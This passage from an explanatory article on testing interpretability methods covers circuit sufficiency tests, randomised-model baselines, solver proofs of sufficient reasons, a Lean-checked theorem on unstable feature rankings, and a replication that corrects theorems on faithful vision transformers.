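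Their sufficiency test is much less demanding, but it puts the burden of proof on the circuit, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits at reproducing the model's scores. To reject this at the 5% significance level with 100 random circuits, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits did so even when the random circuits were 90% of the size of the whole model. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits that were 30% of the model's size. These circuits are clearly not arbitrary pieces of the network, but a circuit can beat random ones and still be a poor substitute for the model.

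The results also depend on the replacement values. Removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Comparisons with random models

An attribution method may produce convincing results even for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same method on randomised versions of the model, for example with shuffled or reinitialised weights. For B randomised models, the p-value is

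p = (1 + number of randomised models that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

If a map from the trained model beats the maps from 20 randomised ones on a deletion test, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one randomised model's map scores as well, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. A low p-value shows that the map's score depends on something the model learned. This dependence is a useful minimum requirement, but it is much weaker than sufficiency.

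According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, researchers still disagree about how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. It suggests measuring how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains, as R² does for a regression. For relevance maps, one could similarly measure how much behaviour varies among inputs with the same map, as a share of its total variance. If the share is zero, the map is sufficient, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. For text, one would have to group similar maps, because exact matches are rare.

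### Proving that some tokens fix the prediction

A solver can sometimes prove that a set of tokens is a sufficient reason, meaning that the model makes the same prediction whatever the other tokens are. Sampling cannot prove this because it can miss rare failures. If income and existing debt are a sufficient reason for rejecting one loan application, the model will reject every application with the same income and debt. The guarantee does not cover applications where either value is different.

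*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes three weaker versions. The baseline version requires the prediction to stay the same when fixed baseline values replace the other features. The robust version requires it to stay the same when the other features take any values within a small distance of their current ones. The probabilistic version draws the other features' values from a distribution and requires the prediction to stay the same with at least a stated probability.

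We can check the baseline version with a single run of the model and estimate the probabilistic version by sampling. The robust version and the full definition need a proof because they cover too many cases to try. For example, if we keep four tokens of a ten-token prompt and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ ways to fill in the other six.

A verifier computes bounds on what each layer can output instead of trying every possible input. Suppose an attention head gives the kept token an attention score of 2 and a value of 1, while every other token can have a score from 0 to 1 and a value from −1 to 1. The model predicts "positive" if the head's output is above zero. In the worst case, all the other tokens have a score of 1 and a value of −1.

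| Other tokens | Smallest weight on the kept token | Smallest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.48 | −0.05 |

The kept token therefore guarantees a positive prediction with one or two other tokens. With three, the proof fails, but the prediction may still always be positive, because the vocabulary may contain no word with both a score of 1 and a value of −1. The verifier has to return "unknown" unless it finds actual words that change the prediction. In a deep transformer, the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

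In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for ordinary feed-forward networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is even harder. A common compromise is to start with all the features and try to remove them one at a time, keeping a feature only if the verifier cannot prove that the others still in the set are enough. This takes one proof attempt per feature. If every attempt gives a definite answer, no feature in the final set is redundant, though a different set may be smaller.

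*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up this process by first working on a smaller network, built so that any sufficient reason for it is also one for the original. A sufficient reason found this way may contain more features than necessary, because the smaller network only approximates the original. The method then restores detail to the network in stages and removes features until the reason is minimal for the original network as well.

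### Circuits that a solver can check

Softmax attention and layer normalisation are hard to express in the logic that solvers handle well, so Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changed the model to make proofs possible. The paper's claims are about circuits rather than kept tokens, but it shows what is needed to apply a solver to a transformer the size of GPT-2 small.

Somani replaced softmax with sparsemax, a similar but piecewise-linear function, and replaced the smooth activation functions with a variant of ReLU. After training, Somani gradually removed all the layer normalisation. The resulting model had a loss of 3.206 on web text, compared with 3.134 for an ordinary version trained the same way. Somani then replaced selected attention heads with short programs that choose tokens by their identity and position, and retrained only the parts that use the programs' outputs.

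The final circuit decides whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quote mark. It has three edges, running from the embedding through the first feed-forward block and one program to the output. The solver proved four properties for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

1. The circuit makes the same choice as a simple reference program on every prompt.
2. Irrelevant changes to a prompt do not affect the choice.
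3. Removing any one of the three edges changes the choice on at least some prompts. For each edge, there were 640 such prompts.
4. Changing every entry of the final internal vector by up to 0.01 never changes the choice.

The whole check took 67 seconds. Running the circuit on each prompt would check the first three properties nearly as well, although exact arithmetic removes any doubt about rounding. The fourth property covers infinitely many changes, so it needs a proof. Let y be the chosen token and t the alternative, with unembedding vectors u_y and u_t. A change of at most ε in each entry can reduce the gap between their logits by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of u_y − u_t. If the gap is 0.6 and u_y − u_t is (2, −1), y's logit stays above t's for any ε below 0.6/3 = 0.2. Across Somani's prompts, the smallest such limit was 0.015.

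Somani explicitly limits the proof to the rebuilt model and those 1,280 prompts, and reports a counterexample from outside the list. The proof also compares only two quote marks, not the whole vocabulary. A similar task with brackets was much harder to localise, and the only circuit that got every case right kept all 144 attention heads.

An experiment on a model with about 8,000 parameters shows why matching outputs was not enough. When Somani replaced a head with a program and retrained the whole model, the model recovered its original behaviour by bypassing the program. In the larger model, Somani therefore froze every parameter outside the program so that retraining could not create a bypass. One version of the small model, with a special normalisation layer, passed the fourth test, but a second training run of the same design gave "unknown" for half of the inputs, even though no input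 was found where the choice changed.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits with guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs and of replacement values. The guarantee over replacement values addresses the problem that Shi and colleagues met, because a circuit's quality no longer depends on one choice of replacement. The method also guarantees minimality, which is harder than it may seem because components can cancel each other out. Suppose three components contribute 5, −5 and 1 to an output. Removing either of the first two alone changes the output by 5, so both look necessary, but removing them together changes nothing. A search that removes one component at a time would keep all three.

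### A theorem checked in Lean

A proof can cover every function or every model at once, provided that each step is correct. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so that a small program can check every step. *The Attribution Impossibility*, from May 2026, includes 305 theorems and lemmas that Lean has checked. Its main theorem concerns features ranked by their overall importance, such as their average absolute SHAP scores, in models trained from different random seeds. A ranking is

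- **faithful** to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model;
- **stable** if it is the same for every model;
- **complete** if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model scores j higher and another scores k higher. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it places j above k for every model, including the one that scores k higher, so it is not faithful to that model. In 50 models trained on breast cancer data, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places at a rate of 48%, close to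 the 50% expected if their order were random.

This proof is so short that a reader can check it without Lean. Lean was more useful for the other results, such as how strongly a model favours one of two correlated features. These results rest on 16 axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Two of the original axioms led to contradictions. One stated that in any collection of models, each feature of a group dominates equally often, which is false for a collection of identical models. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so Lean would have accepted proofs of false statements. The corrected version assumes this balance only in the theorems that need it. A small worked example, also in Lean, satisfies all 14 axioms about models and scores, so these axioms do not contradict one another.

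AI agents wrote most of the formal proofs, taking the total from 49 theorems to 305 in one session. Lean checks the steps regardless of who wrote them, so AI authorship matters less here than it would for an ordinary proof. But people still have to check that the formal statements mean what the paper claims. The total is also a poor measure of depth, since 225 of the 305 proofs have fewer than five lines.

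Lean does not check whether the axioms are true of real models. One axiom specifies how often a boosted decision tree model uses each feature in a correlated group. It implies that the model uses the dominant feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as another, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. The table compares this ratio with measurements.

| Correlation | Ratio implied by the axiom | Measured ratio, depending on tree depth |
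|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.26–2.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.30–2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 1.32–2.62 |

The derivation of the ratio is correct, but the ratio is badly wrong for highly correlated features. The paper treats the ratio as a rough prediction and proposes a correction.

The main theorem uses none of the 16 axioms, so it would apply to a transformer that satisfied the Rashomon property. Two models that rank a pair of features differently are enough to establish the property for that pair. The paper reports a preliminary test with DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, fine-tuned from five random seeds. The researchers ranked neighbouring words by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, including "not" and "bad" in one sentence. No single ranking of such a pair agrees with all five models.

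The theorem takes the scores as given and defines faithfulness as agreement with them, so even then it would not show whether they describe the model correctly. And an auditor who has to explain one fixed loan model does not need a ranking that also holds for models trained from other seeds.

### Re-examining published theorems

Few theorems about faithfulness have been formalized in Lean, so someone has to rework the proofs to find errors. In *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025) did this for a 2024 paper by Lijie Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' method adds random noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and runs the vision transformer on the result. They call a transformer faithful if, for every change to the image up to a given size, the highest-scored parts of the relevance map stay largely the same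 and the predicted probabilities move by no more than a limit γ.

Kurek and colleagues object that this defines robustness rather than faithfulness. A heat map that never changes satisfies the first condition, whatever the model computes. They would prefer to call a model that meets the definition a robust vision transformer.

Kurek and colleagues also downgraded two of Hu and colleagues' theorems to conjectures and proved revised versions. The first theorem states that the predicted class cannot change if γ is at most a certain threshold. The revised version replaces "at most" with "less than". To see why, suppose two classes have original probabilities P = (0.8, 0.2), and let Q be their probabilities after the change. If we measure the change by the Rényi divergence of order 2, D(Q‖P) = log(Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ), the threshold is 0.446.

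| Q | Top class | D(Q‖P) | D(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | Unchanged | 0.422 | 0.290 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | Tie | 0.446 | 0.307 |
| (0.49, 0.51) | Changed | 0.470 | 0.325 |

The classes tie at exactly 0.446, so the original theorem fails only at that boundary. The order of P and Q matters far more. The definition of a faithful transformer uses D(Q‖P), with the changed prediction first, and the theorem works with that order. But Kurek and colleagues' proof uses D(P‖Q), which puts the last row well below the threshold even though the top class has changed.

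The second theorem specifies how much noise the method needs. Kurek and colleagues found that its proof relies on a condition called utility robustness, which Hu and colleagues never define. The proof also solves for the smallest divergence at which the top-scored parts stay the same, but the theorem requires the smallest at which they change. Kurek and colleagues substitute an earlier result that gives the latter.

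Their revised theorem also contains an error. The proof shows that the variance of the noise must exceed two thresholds, but the printed theorem requires it to be at most the larger one. In the two-class example, with image changes of size up to 1, the divergence is at most 1/σ², where σ² is the variance. The variance must therefore exceed 1/0.446, or about 2.24, to guarantee the same prediction. The printed inequality would allow a variance of 0.01, for which the bound on the divergence is 100, too large to guarantee the same prediction. If the theorem and its proof were both written in Lean, Lean would reject the proof because its inequality points the opposite way from the theorem's.

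The experiments held up better than the proofs. Kurek and colleagues altered images to mislead the model and compared the resulting heat maps with the outline of the object in each image. The table shows their average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one vision transformer. Transformer attribution combines gradients with LRP scores, Rollout combines attention weights across layers, and GradCAM is a gradient-based method.

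| Method | Hu and colleagues | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Rollout | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| GradCAM | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Transformer attribution with noise and denoising | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The new method improved transformer attribution in both studies, but most of the other methods did much worse in the replication. Kurek and colleagues also point out, without explaining it, a regular pattern in the original results: each of the first five methods scores exactly 0.02 higher than the one before it, and nearly the same pattern holds for other models and datasets. Hu and colleagues told them that the public code was out of date but did not provide the newer version, which may account for the higher original scores.

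Adding noise and denoising to other attribution methods helped in some cases. On a second vision transformer, it raised the overlap for transformer attribution from 0.46 to 0.60 but lowered it for raw attention from 0.44 to 0.38. It also increased the running time from about one hour to ten, so Kurek and colleagues dispute the original claim that the method is efficient.

Overlap with an object's outline is a weak test of faithfulness, because the model may be using the background. Kurek and colleagues therefore also ran deletion tests, measuring the model's accuracy on a sample of 4,000 images. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as in the original study, with the noise-and-denoising versions ahead.
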